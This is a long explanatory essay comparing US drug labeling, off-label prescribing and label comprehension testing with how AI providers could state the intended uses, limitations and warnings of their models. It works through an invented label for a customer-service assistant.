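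Vascepa gives some support to both sides. In December 2019, a month after the survey of doctors appeared, the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Approves Vascepa to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk*, 2019). The approval covers patients on statins who have raised triglycerides and either cardiovascular disease or diabetes with at least two other risk factors. Doctors who had already prescribed it to such patients look better in hindsight. But when the company promoted this use, it called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and other triglyceride-lowering drugs had failed in three trials.

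### Why "untested" and "harmful" need different statements

Doctors can infer very little about risk from the term "off-label" alone, because it covers good cancer care as well as the harmful diet-drug combination fen-phen. *Studying the issue of off label prescribing in primary care* points out that a use's absence from a label means only that the FDA has not reviewed it. An AI provider creates the same problem when it publishes a single list of unsupported uses without distinguishing them by risk. Deployers who find that some entries are harmless may stop taking the others seriously.

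Specific information seems to deter people more than a general notice does. The Vascepa researchers also ran an experiment in which each doctor read one of three descriptions of an unnamed drug based on Vascepa. Among doctors who read only about the approved use, 35% believed that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk. Among those who also read the off-label claim with standard disclaimers, 37% believed it. Among those who read the claim along with the evidence, including the three failed trials of similar drugs, 21% did.

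In the interviews with 70 physicians, researchers showed each physician three notices about an off-label use. One summarised a study with unfavourable results, and over three-quarters of the physicians said they would not prescribe the drug for that use or would be less likely to. Slightly fewer than half said the same about a notice that mentioned only that other studies might not support the use. One physician called this vague notice "the one that makes me sleep best at night", because it left the problem undefined. These were stated intentions, and the physicians may have prescribed differently later. About two-thirds of those who prescribed off-label had never seen any unfavourable data about such uses.

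An AI provider that lists untested uses separately from failed ones can also add the closest relevant evidence to each untested use, such as results for a similar language or task, and should include the test result for each failed one. If good evidence supports a use outside the official scope, the provider should consider extending the scope, since warning against that use would repeat the mistake of the outdated cancer labels.

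### Unauthorised AI tools in medicine

Doctors are also using AI outside its limits, for some of the same reasons. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work. They asked how AI had changed the physicians' work and what hindered its use. Without being asked, physicians also mentioned "shadow AI", the paper's term for tools that an organisation has not authorised.

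Most of these tools were general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, which the physicians used through personal accounts on their own devices. One physician entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, without identifying details, and asked for possible diagnoses. Another turned complicated radiology reports into letters patients could understand. Physicians also used the tools to keep up with research, and several had programmed their own out of curiosity.

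Under EU law, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use, and ChatGPT had not passed one. Petersson and colleagues regard the clinical uses as the most serious breach, while administrative and research uses often fall into a grey area that depends on the hospital's own rules. A provider could make the same distinction, because a blanket "not for medical use" applies equally to getting a second opinion on a rare disease and simplifying a letter.

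As the researchers explain it, the physicians were in a similar position to the patient without an approved treatment. They wanted help that their hospitals' official systems didn't offer, and they saw the benefits immediately, while the legal and security risks came later and fell mostly on their employers. Petersson and colleagues conclude that banning the practice is unlikely to end it without other measures, and may make it more hidden. They recommend supervised places to experiment and clearer rules about which uses are allowed.

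This study can't show how common the practice is, because it included only physicians who already used AI. The answers also date from winter 2023–24, when ChatGPT was about a year old. But they show one way out-of-scope use can happen that a provider could easily overlook. The physicians were using tools their hospitals had never bought, so no procurement officer or engineer was there to read a system card.

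A clinician in the United States may lawfully use an authorised AI device in ways the FDA has not approved, just as with a drug. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a law journal note, says the FDA had not considered what this means for AI devices. The note argues that clinicians are not trained to judge such uses. A device may have learned from data on a narrow population, and its workings are too opaque for anyone to see why it produced a result. Even a doctor who knows a great deal about children may be unable to tell whether software built to read adults' scans is reading a child's scan correctly.

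The note proposes binding FDA rules, cooperation with the Federal Trade Commission (which polices misleading advertising), and state regulation to fill the gaps. It is a legal argument and doesn't count how often clinicians use AI devices off-label, but its point about expertise is persuasive. It suggests that the defence of off-label prescribing, which assumes a professional who can weigh the evidence for the new use, is weaker for AI.

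Marketing may encourage clinicians to expect more from a device than the regulator checked. Clark and colleagues compared the marketing of 119 devices with their FDA clearance summaries (reported in Craven, 2023, *Study: Some devices claim AI/ML capabilities in marketing*). The marketing for 23 devices, about a fifth, did not match the clearance. For 15 of these, it claimed AI capabilities that the summary did not mention, and for the other 8 it hinted at them with terms such as "smart" analytics.

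Clark and colleagues were looking for undisclosed AI, so the result doesn't mean that a fifth of companies advertise their devices for unapproved patients or diseases. They also stressed that they were not accusing anyone of selling unsafe products. But a hospital that buys a device for its advertised AI may be relying on a feature that the FDA never assessed. In an accompanying commentary, Shah and colleagues worried that developers would learn that such claims carry no penalty, as has often happened with drug promotion.

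### Ranking the foreseeable uses

A provider can rank out-of-scope uses by how likely they are, how much harm they could do, and how much benefit people would lose by avoiding them. The numbers below are invented estimates for the online shops' customer-service assistant discussed earlier, which was tested only in English and leaked an address from a pasted email. They assume the provider has 100 shops as customers.

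| Out-of-scope use | Shops likely to allow it | Possible harm | Benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted email threads | 90 | Serious, and seen in testing | Small, since customers can retype the question |
| Conversations in Spanish | 60 | Serious, but nobody has measured the risk | Large for customers who speak little English |
| Writing product descriptions | 40 | Slight | Moderate, in staff time |
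| Advice on combining medicines | 5 | Severe | Moderate, since customers can ask a pharmacist |

To estimate how likely shops are to use the assistant outside its stated limits, the provider should start with the causes of off-label prescribing. It can ask whether shops have an approved tool for the job, whether the assistant will do the job without extra work, and whether its own sales staff have suggested that use. Support questions are also useful, because a shop that asks how to switch on Spanish has probably already decided to use it.

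Many organisations score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, which gives a rare fatal error (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). It is safer to put any use that could kill or seriously injure someone near the top, however few shops are likely to allow it. In the example, pasted emails and advice on medicines would come first, then Spanish, then product descriptions.

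How much shops would lose by obeying each limit then helps the provider choose a response. Shops lose little by giving up pasted emails, so a firm prohibition is reasonable and many will probably accept it. They would lose a lot from a ban on Spanish, and the Swedish physicians' behaviour suggests that some would ignore it, so Spanish should be tested first. Product descriptions could become part of the intended use if a quick test goes well.

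The first estimates will often be wrong. The provider can improve them by asking each shop to record what it uses the assistant for, much as the Quebec system made doctors enter a reason for every prescription.

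## Sorting limits into the parts of a label

With a ranked list, the provider knows which limits to deal with first, but a shop that receives the list still has to work out what to do about each one. Some limits rule out a use, some allow it with a precaution, and some mean only that nobody has studied it. A US drug label puts these three kinds of limit in separate sections, each with its own standard of evidence.

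### What each part of a drug label is for

The standards come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) and from FDA guidance for manufacturers on how to follow it. Six parts of the label deal with limits, and they appear here in the order a doctor encounters them.

| Part | What puts something there | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | A risk of death or serious injury, ordinarily shown by data from patients | Weigh it before prescribing, or take the step that prevents it |
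| Indications and usage | Substantial evidence that the drug works for this disease | Consider the drug for these patients |
| Limitations of use | Reasonable concern or uncertainty about a particular use | Generally avoid that use |
| Contraindications | A known hazard that clearly outweighs any possible benefit | Never use the drug in that situation |
| Warnings and precautions | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant harm | Monitor the patient, adjust the dose or take another stated step |
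| Use in specific populations | The available data on groups such as children and pregnant women, or the fact that there are none | Judge the individual case |

An indication can be broader or narrower than the study behind it. The FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2018), a draft guidance, gives the example of a trial that enrolled adults of certain ages. If nothing suggests that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in other adults, the indication can read "in adults". It can be narrower than the trial when, for instance, only patients with a certain genetic marker benefited. Details of the studies go elsewhere on the label, because a doctor who saw "two 12-week trials" under the indication might stop a long-term treatment after 12 weeks.

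A limitation of use discourages a use without forbidding it. One of the draft's examples is an imaginary blood-pressure drug for patients aged one and over, with the limitation that it can harm kidney development in younger babies. Another is a drug that treats migraines but failed to prevent them in several trials. Missing data alone generally does not justify a limitation, because every label would then need one for every group the trials left out.

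The standard for a contraindication is much higher. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) asks for a well-established causal link and a risk that outweighs the potential benefit to any patient. A manufacturer can contraindicate a use before anyone has come to harm, but only with supporting data, such as animal studies or experience with related drugs. The manufacturer should then state on the label that nobody has yet seen the reaction with this drug. Purely theoretical dangers do not belong in the section. If there are no known contraindications, the section must read "None".

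A manufacturer needs only reasonable evidence of a causal link to include a warning and must not wait for certainty. Whether a side effect deserves a warning also depends on the disease being treated, so nausea may deserve one on a hay fever drug but not on a cancer drug. The 2011 FDA guidance advises against the phrase "use with caution" and recommends naming a specific action, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring. It also keeps "Do not use" out of the warnings section so that doctors don't mistake a precaution for a prohibition.

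Drug labels state missing data in the section on use in specific populations. If human or animal data on a drug in pregnancy are missing, the manufacturer must say so. The label must also give the usual US rates of birth defects and miscarriage for comparison. A doctor can then see that nobody has studied the drug in pregnant women and not mistake this for a finding of harm.

A boxed warning is for a reaction so serious that the doctor has to weigh it against the benefit, a serious reaction that correct use can prevent, or a drug that the FDA approved only with restrictions. It can also warn against a foreseeable misuse. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, carries a boxed warning against taking it to lose weight, because large doses can be life-threatening. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) includes this example in its review of boxed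 warnings from 2015 to January 2024.

Evidence gathered after drugs went on sale supported 78% of the new and revised warnings in that review. Risks can also move to a less prominent part of the label or be removed from it. In 2020 the FDA removed the boxed warning about amputations from the diabetes drug canagliflozin after new trials suggested a lower risk. In 2021 it moved a warning about suddenly stopping propranolol, a heart drug, from the box to the warnings and precautions section.

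### Why ranking matters

The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) introduced the present format. Labels had become longer and more complex, making it harder for doctors to find the most critical information. The FDA's main remedy was a half-page summary at the top, called Highlights, which includes any boxed warning, shortened to no more than 20 lines.

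Highlights also lists recent major changes to the label. The FDA restricted this list to clinically important changes, because including every corrected typing error would hide them. An entry must stay for at least a year and then be removed at the next printing, since doctors might ignore a list of "recent" changes that were several years old. The agency also tightened the wording on contraindications because it had decided that hypothetical hazards made the section less useful.

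The new format did not stop labels from growing. In a study reported in Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, Duke and colleagues used software to count the side effects on 5,602 labels online in December 2009. The median label listed 49, and the longest list had 525. Labels for newer drugs listed more than those for older drugs, even though the 2006 format applied to the newer ones. The researchers concluded that the FDA's guidelines did not appear to have reduced over-warning.

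That comparison is rough, because newer drugs may have had more thorough safety monitoring. A long list of minor effects also does less harm near the back of a label than among the warnings. But no doctor will weigh 525 side effects before writing a prescription.

Lawsuits are one reason labels grow. When the FDA introduced Highlights, Pharmaceutical Executive reported that drug companies feared claims from patients who suffered a side effect "hidden" in the full text. The FDA replied that federal law should block claims that a company failed to highlight a risk, as long as the risk appeared somewhere on the label. This was the agency's reading of the law in 2006, and a cautious company could not assume every court would agree.

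Courts recognise that too many warnings can be harmful. Bexis, who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, has collected such rulings. In one, a 1989 pesticide case, a federal court in New York reasoned that putting every possible warning on a label could "dilute the most important instructions". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes a similar point. But injured people usually sue over a missing warning. It is much harder to prove that someone overlooked a warning because of all the others around it, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep adding more.

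Even the highest rank of warning can become crowded. Bindel and Seifert (2026) report in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* that 626 drugs carried boxed warnings at the end of 2025, and that the average box covered 1.6 types of harm. Any one doctor prescribes only a fraction of those drugs, so the total matters less than it seems to. But a pain specialist could see a box on 19 different opioids and 19 anti-inflammatory drugs, and may stop noticing it.

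Suppose the provider of the customer-service assistant sends shops a list of 40 equally prominent cautions, with occasional spelling mistakes first and pasted emails at number 31. After a leak, the provider's lawyer could point to number 31, but the shop's engineer probably stopped reading long before that. The label's design is at fault, and the provider can fix it much as the FDA tried to, by limiting the space at the top so that a new entry has to displace a less important one.

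### Three proposals for AI labels

In 2024 Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT proposed "responsible use" labels for AI in health care, modelled on drug labels. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should make the time, place and manner of a model's intended use obvious. Medical practice changed during the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, so it matters whether a model's training data come from that period. Models tend to perform worse when hospitals move them to a new location.

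Time and place are less informative for a generative model that can do many jobs, so Ghassemi wants developers of these models to separate approved from unapproved uses. For example, a developer might test a model for turning patients' notes into billing codes and find that it overbills for certain conditions. The label would disclose the overbilling and list deciding who sees a specialist as an unapproved use, even though the model could do it. Developers and deployers would write the first label together, and someone else, such as a federal health agency, would check the claims before deployment.

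*"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023) proposes eleven types of information for the labels of medical AI, including the type of model, indications for use, test performance, details of the data sets, limitations and warnings, and privacy and security. The design would resemble the nutrition table on packaged food. For a system that keeps learning after release, Gerke wants a "dynamic" label that changes with it.

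Gerke opens with an invented patient, Alicia, who is Black. A skin-cancer detector misses her melanoma because its developers trained it mostly on images of white skin, and the label did not mention this. A nutrition-style label would show the racial breakdown of the training images, but a busy dermatologist would still have to notice the figure and work out what it meant for Alicia. By the FDA's standard, the skewed data give reasonable grounds for concern and would justify a limitation of use that names patients with dark skin. A label that followed the order of Gerke's list would also put warnings eighth, after background such as the type of model and the data sets.

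The third proposal comes from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, which runs a test programme for medical AI called the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, reports what delegates from industry, health care, universities and regulators said in February 2026 about the intended purpose of products built on language models. The delegates thought that a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it counts as a medical device, regardless of its maker's disclaimers. They also suggested that the maker of a non-medical product could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and what stops it from gradually becoming one.

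| Proposal | General-purpose models | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible-use labels | List approved and unapproved uses | Disclose when the developer trained the model and the period its data cover |
| Eleven types of information | Covers medical devices, though other AI products could borrow the format | Change the label as the system learns |
| AI Airlock workshop | Judge by function and risk; models outside medical regulation should stop giving medical advice | Assess the product again if its purpose changes |

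The MHRA report is the most useful of the three on updates, because it separates routine changes from important ones. A manufacturer can handle a small change through its ordinary quality procedures. If a change broadens the product's diagnostic claims, increases its influence on clinical decisions or makes it more autonomous, the product's intended purpose may have changed, and it may need a new assessment. A purely dynamic label could miss this, because it could keep showing accurate figures for a product that now does a different job.

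A change can also make a product less safe without altering its purpose. A new version of the customer-service assistant might answer the same questions but leak more addresses. An AI label therefore needs a rule for changes of purpose and a version number that shows which system the company tested.

### A label for the customer-service assistant

A typical disclaimer for the assistant might read: "Responses may be inaccurate or inappropriate. We have not validated the assistant for all languages, integrations or use cases. Use with caution." The disclaimer is true, but a shop could read it and still launch the assistant with pasted emails as input and full access to the database. Here are four entries from a better label, each next to the closest words in the disclaimer.

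| Part | Label | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Version 2.1 is for answering single questions in English from an online shop's customers, without access to customer records or other tools. | None |
| Limitation of use | We advise against connecting version 2.1 to an order database. We have not tested this, and the assistant could open the wrong customer's record. | "not validated … for all … integrations" |
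| Contraindication | Do not let customers paste email threads into the chat. When our testers did this, the assistant revealed another customer's address. | "may be inaccurate or inappropriate" |
| Warning | The assistant can reveal personal data from its training. It did not do so in 3,000 test questions, but for similar questions the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Before launch, switch on a filter that blocks any customer's address, phone number or order number that the person chatting did not type. Send blocked replies to a member of staff. | "Use with caution" |

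The indication omits the 3,000 questions, as a drug's indication omits its trials. The limit to "single questions" is awkward because most customers will want to reply. The company could argue that the second exchange is similar enough to the first for the result to carry over, just as the FDA lets some trials stand for all adults. If it can't justify that claim, it should test longer conversations soon, because few shops will end the chat after one answer.

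Database access is a limitation of use because there is a specific reason for concern, but nobody has seen the assistant open the wrong record. A contraindication would go beyond the evidence and rule out a valuable use, since many customers only want to know where their parcel is. Spanish belongs lower down, in the equivalent of the section on specific populations, with the words "We have no data on conversations in Spanish." If an earlier version had leaked more data in other languages, the company would have grounds to move Spanish up to the limitations of use.

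Pasted emails meet the standard for a contraindication only if the company is confident that they caused the leak. To check, it should run the same questions many times with and without the emails. If the leaks appear only with the emails, the prohibition is easy to justify. The company should still fix the fault and remove the entry once a new test confirms the fix, as the amputation warning was removed from canagliflozin's box.

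The warning applies even to a shop that follows the rest of the label. The leak in the email test is reasonable evidence that the assistant can disclose personal data. If many of the test questions were variations of one another, the company should print a higher figure than 1 in 1,000. An engineer can build the filter and a manager can check that it is on, but nobody can build or check "use with caution". The company still has to find out whether shops understand the wording as intended.

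The label has no boxed warning yet. The most likely subject for one is advice on combining medicines, because a wrong answer could kill someone. But the company has not tested for this, and a boxed warning based only on a guess would make readers take the next one less seriously. A few hundred test questions about common medicines would probably settle whether the warning is needed. If the assistant gives even one dangerous answer, the box should name the danger and require shops to block such questions.

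### Whether a general-purpose model can have an indication

The assistant does one task, so it is easy to label. The model it runs on may also translate contracts and debug code, and nobody could test everything it can do. On this view, an indication for a general-purpose model would either be too vague to help or leave out most of what people use the model for.

But an indication only has to state what the evidence supports. The label of the cancer drug oxaliplatin leaves out many accepted uses, but doctors can still learn from it which uses the FDA has reviewed. The provider can also attach the label to a tested configuration, meaning a version of the model with its instructions, tools, filters and languages. If the label covers "Version 2.1, in English, without tools" and the shop connects its order database, the shop has created a new configuration that the label doesn't cover.

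The two products at the AI Airlock workshop show how this can work. TORTUS listens to medical consultations and writes up the notes. Nu is a health coach that its maker, Numan, presents as a wellness tool. Both use large language models, but the delegates could discuss when each product would take on a new purpose without listing everything a language model can do. TORTUS would do so if it went from writing notes to supporting a diagnosis, and Nu might do so if it began explaining customers' own blood test results.

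Testing configurations costs money, and their number grows quickly. Four languages, five sets of tools and three filters make 60 combinations. The provider would have to test some and decide which others are similar enough for the results to apply. A company that builds a product on the model often knows its own configuration best, so it could do some of the testing, although a small company may not have anyone who can. Updates would be less of a burden than for drugs, because a company can rerun an automated test in hours, while a clinical trial can take years.

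The provider's own chat service is a configuration too, but open-ended chatbots remain a problem because people ask them every kind of question, as the Swedish physicians did with ChatGPT. The workshop's delegates wanted models outside medical regulation to stop giving medical advice, partly because strict limits on regulated tools could drive patients to unregulated ones. But a complete stop would also prevent harmless help, such as rewriting a radiology report in plain language.

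For these services, labeling each safety guarantee makes more sense than listing every approved task. OpenAI could state, for example, that its safeguards against writing attack code apply to any use of the hosted service while the monitor is on. A deployer would then know when the guarantee holds, but would still have to find out whether the model performs well on their own task.

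## Wording a limit and testing whether readers understand it

Much of the evidence on how people read short written limits comes from the warning stickers that American pharmacies put on medicine bottles. For *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana. They showed each patient eight common stickers and asked what each one meant. The table gives the percentage who explained five of the stickers correctly, by school reading level (sixth grade is roughly age 11 to 12).

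| Sticker | Sixth grade or below | Seventh to eighth | Ninth or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| A warning against dairy products, antacids and iron within an hour of the medicine | 0% | 6% | 14% |

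Most engineers would belong in the right-hand column, where the results for the last two stickers are still very poor. This is partly because patients had to mention every part of the message, so someone who remembered the dairy products and antacids but forgot the iron got no credit. If a patient had an independent 60% chance of mentioning each of three parts, the chance of mentioning all three would be 22%. Counting partial answers as failures is still reasonable, because a patient who forgets the iron can take the medicine wrongly.

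Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy*, looked more closely at the 74 weakest readers from the same group. Some took "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" to mean the opposite, and one answered "chew it up so it will dissolve". The pictures often added to the confusion. One patient thought the picture on that sticker showed someone who had swallowed a nickel. Of the 74 patients, 31 also ranked the stickers by colour, taking red to mean danger, yellow to mean caution and the other colours to mean mere recommendations. A provider that uses colour on a label should therefore match it to the seriousness of each limit.

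People who can repeat an instruction can't always carry it out. MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* describes a study, also led by Davis, of 395 patients at three clinics. About 84% could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". When asked to count out a day's pills, 80% of those with adequate literacy got the number right, compared with 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% of those with low literacy. The task needs a little arithmetic (two times two), so it may have partly tested number skills. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that 374 of 1,975 answers across all five medicines in the study were wrong, and that just over half of the errors concerned the dose.

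Readers of the customer-service assistant's label have to do a similar calculation. An engineer could repeat the label's figure of 1 in 1,000 without working out that it allows up to 200 disclosures a day at the online shop. The provider can do the multiplication for them.

### Rules for wording a limit

Plainer wording helps readers understand warnings. Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010) describes a later study of 500 patients in Chicago and Shreveport. Patients who saw standard stickers interpreted 80% of the warnings correctly, compared with 91% for those who saw simplified text and 92% for those who saw simplified text with new icons. The icons made no clear difference overall but did help weaker readers, probably because the researchers had developed them with patients.

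**Each sentence should give only one instruction.** Most patients missed part of "Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date)", even though its words are fairly ordinary. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies and concluded that putting several steps on one line seems to hinder understanding. One of those studies, of 120 adults, found that new stickers with one instruction each worked better than the existing ones. The new stickers also used plainer words, so it is hard to tell how much separating the instructions helped.

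The assistant's label breaks this rule. It tells shops to "switch on a filter that blocks any customer's address, phone number or order number that the person chatting did not type". Here is the same instruction in separate sentences:

- Switch on the personal-data filter before launch.
- Set it to block addresses, phone numbers and order numbers.
- Let it pass details that the customer typed in the same chat.

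This version takes up more space, but an engineer can tick off each line, and the company can test whether engineers understand each one.

**A limit should name an action.** The drug warning "For external use only" is written at a first-grade level, yet 92% of the weakest readers could not explain it. Davis and colleagues suggest they struggled because it uses an unfamiliar word and does not tell patients what to do. Some patients thought it meant "use extreme caution". Participants in another study preferred "on your skin" to "external".

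Exact times help for the same reason. In the study of 395 patients, 90% understood "Take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m.", compared with 83% for "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". An older study in the review by Maghroudi and colleagues asked 37 elderly patients how many tablets a day they would take if the label read one every six hours. Only 22% answered four, though some of the others may have left out doses that fell while they were asleep.

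On the assistant's label, "We have no data on conversations in Spanish" has the same fault as "For external use only". The company could add: "If you want to offer Spanish, ask us to test it before you switch it on."

**A number should come with its denominator.** *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025) presents a label for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The label's summary gives an accuracy of 84%, based on a study of 400,000 patients. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 wearers have the condition, and that the app is right about 84% of the people who have it and 84% of those who don't. It would then alert 17 people who have the condition and 157 who don't. Only about one alert in ten would be correct, though a reader of the label might assume that 84% are.

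The "drug facts box", which the American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed for prescription drugs, avoids this problem by putting benefits and harms in numbers. A similar box could help a shop decide about pasted emails. Suppose the company put the same 500 customer questions to the assistant with and without an email thread, and got these results:

| | Without the email | With the email |
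|---|---|---|
| Conversations tested | 500 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 430 | 445 |
| Another customer's address revealed | 0 | 15 |

Readers can see from this table that the emails produced 15 more correct answers and 15 leaks. The shop couldn't weigh the benefit against the risk if it were told only that "pasted emails improve accuracy but may carry privacy risks," even though that is also true.

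**Double negatives are best avoided.** This rule has less direct evidence. Maghroudi and colleagues sort the findings of their review by features such as plain language, numbers and abbreviations, with no category for negatives. The best support comes from the patients who took "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" to mean the opposite. Wolf and colleagues explain that weak readers often pick out a word or two they recognise and guess the rest. Strong readers in a hurry may do something similar. A reader who misses either negative in "Do not run the assistant without the filter" gets the instruction backwards, so "Keep the filter on" is safer.

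### How the FDA tests a label

A label can follow good wording rules and still not work. For over-the-counter drugs, the FDA sometimes requires the manufacturer to test the label on ordinary people, who will use the drug without a doctor's help. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to run these tests.

The manufacturer first chooses the messages that would do the most harm if misunderstood. Before the study starts, it sets a target for each message, such as 90% correct answers. The target should reflect how serious a mistake would be. The study meets the target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it, so a good result from a small sample may not be enough.

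Most questions should test whether people can apply the label. In one of the FDA's examples, Sally is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and the participant has to say whether that is okay. Half of the people who guess will be right, so the interviewer then asks for the reason. The guidance warns against leading questions and against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, which people who don't know will choose because it sounds responsible. Participants can look back at the label at any time, since the study tests understanding, not memory.

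The participants have to include poor readers. The guidance advises manufacturers to measure literacy with a short reading test, because years of education don't reliably indicate it. The FDA usually asks that about a third of participants have limited literacy, as the FDA (2023) explains in a briefing document on Opill, a contraceptive pill whose manufacturer wanted to sell it without a prescription.

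*Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 703 people aged 11 to 50 about the label for Opill. The researchers tested 14 important messages against a target of 90%, and nine met it. For each of the other five, at least 85% of participants gave a correct or acceptable answer, and the lower confidence limits were all above 82%. Grindlay and colleagues describe the label as well understood. The FDA's reviewers were less satisfied, and wrote that understanding of the warning for people who have had breast cancer "did not approach" the target.

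The FDA approved the pill anyway. Its reviewers treat the thresholds as targets, not "hard stops", so they can weigh a missed target against a drug's benefits, here including the prevention of unintended pregnancies. An AI provider might want the same flexibility, but it would have a financial interest in excusing a missed target on its own label, whereas the FDA was judging another organisation's product with advice from outside experts.

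### An example with 100 engineers

Suppose the assistant's provider shows its label to 100 engineers who work for deployers and asks them whether the privacy guarantee covers conversations in Spanish. 90 correctly answer no. The provider decided beforehand that the lower end of the 95% interval for the share of correct answers must exceed 85%.

For 90 correct answers out of 100, Wilson's method, a common one, gives an interval of about 83% to 94%. The exact method, which the FDA uses in these studies, gives 82% to 95%. The label fails by both methods and would need 93 correct answers to pass by the exact one.

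A larger sample would make the estimate more precise. If 270 of 300 engineers answered correctly, the proportion would still be 90%, but the lower limit would be about 86% and the label would pass. A sample of 100 is too small for this target. Even if 90% of all engineers understood the label, the chance of 93 or more correct answers would be only about one in five. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need roughly 370 engineers.

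A provider with 100 shops as customers probably can't find that many among them. It could recruit engineers from elsewhere, since any engineer should be able to understand the label. The FDA's studies similarly include people who have no interest in taking the drug.

The comprehension target should depend on the limit. It might be tolerable for 15% of engineers to misunderstand the position on Spanish if the filter is on. For pasted emails, which have already caused a leak, the provider might want at least 95% of engineers to understand the limit.

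Even 90 correct answers may overstate how many engineers understood. If 80 knew the answer and the other 20 guessed, about 10 of them would guess right, for a total of 90. The provider should also ask "Why do you say that?" An engineer who answers "No, because nobody has tested it" has understood, but one who answers "No, because it failed in Spanish" has confused an untested use with a failed one. The FDA recommends recording people's exact words partly because mistakes like this show which part of the label to rewrite. The provider should then test the new version on different engineers.

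For this label, low literacy is less of a concern than unfamiliarity with AI or English. A procurement officer may read well and still not know that connecting a database counts as giving the assistant a tool. The provider should include readers unfamiliar with AI or English in the test and report their results separately, because an average can hide a group that did badly. It should also check what they know with a few short questions, since a job title is probably no better a guide to knowledge of AI than years of schooling are to literacy.

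### Whether readers apply a limit to themselves

Someone may correctly apply a warning to a hypothetical person and still not notice that it applies to them. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes a separate kind of study, in which people read the label and decide whether they themselves could use the drug. The manufacturer then compares their decisions with their medical histories.

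Opill did badly on one part of this test. The label told people to ask a doctor first if they had bleeding between periods and had not already discussed it with one. According to the FDA, more than half of the participants in that position wrongly decided the pill was suitable for them.

The choice of denominator can hide such a result. Suppose 100 shops read the assistant's label and decide whether to launch it as planned. Eighty have plans that break no limit, and all of them rightly go ahead. The other 20 plan to let customers paste emails, and 10 of them launch anyway. The right decision is made by 90% of all the shops, but by only half of those that need to change their plans. The FDA guidance allows a study to use either figure as its main result, depending on what matters most. A study of a prohibition should use the second.

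Neither kind of study can predict what people will do once they have the product. The warning against taking Opill with other hormonal contraceptives met its comprehension target, yet 11 people in the actual-use trial, about 1%, reported combining them. Some people understand a warning but ignore it, as many prescribers do. Comprehension testing is still worth doing because it is cheap and can find a bad sentence before anyone relies on it.

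### Labels for medical AI

Researchers have begun to test AI labels on patients, but so far they have mostly studied what makes patients trust a device. Yoo and colleagues showed 18 heart patients two prototype labels, one for a smartwatch app and one for a system that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Each label had eight screens, covering topics such as warnings, accuracy, limitations and regulatory status. The patients wanted more detailed information, and they valued outside signs of trustworthiness, such as approval by a regulator.

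Where there were no results from ordinary use, the prototypes included the non-claim "This device has not been evaluated in the real world." The sentence is short and plain, and would be hard to mistake for a report of failure, but it leaves out what the patient should do. For the watch, the next sentence could be "If you feel unwell, call your doctor even if the watch gives no alert."

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, ran two survey experiments with 340 US patients, using labels for a similar heart-monitoring app. In one, patients chose one label from each of 16 pairs. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, a health care provider's oversight and the app's advantages over usual care each made patients about 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app. In the other, patients rated four labels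 each and said they understood them well.

These results can help a designer decide what patients want to know, but they are much less informative about limits. The patients judged their own understanding, which is a weak measure, since some people in the pill-counting test could repeat the instruction but not follow it. The researchers also measured trust and willingness to use the app, but a good limit should make some people less willing to use it. One of the eight types of information they varied was meant to cover the app's limitations, including when not to use it, but in the experiments it varied only in whether the developer had validated the app on its own data or on outside data. No patient had to decide whether a prohibition applied to them, and neither study measured whether anyone stayed within a device's limits.

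A self-selection study could begin to fill this gap. Suppose the watch's label said, "Do not use this app if a doctor has already told you that you have atrial fibrillation." The researchers could recruit people with that diagnosis and count how many decide not to use the app. If the label made those people trust the app more, it would have failed, even if they found it clear.

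## Which drug warnings changed prescribing

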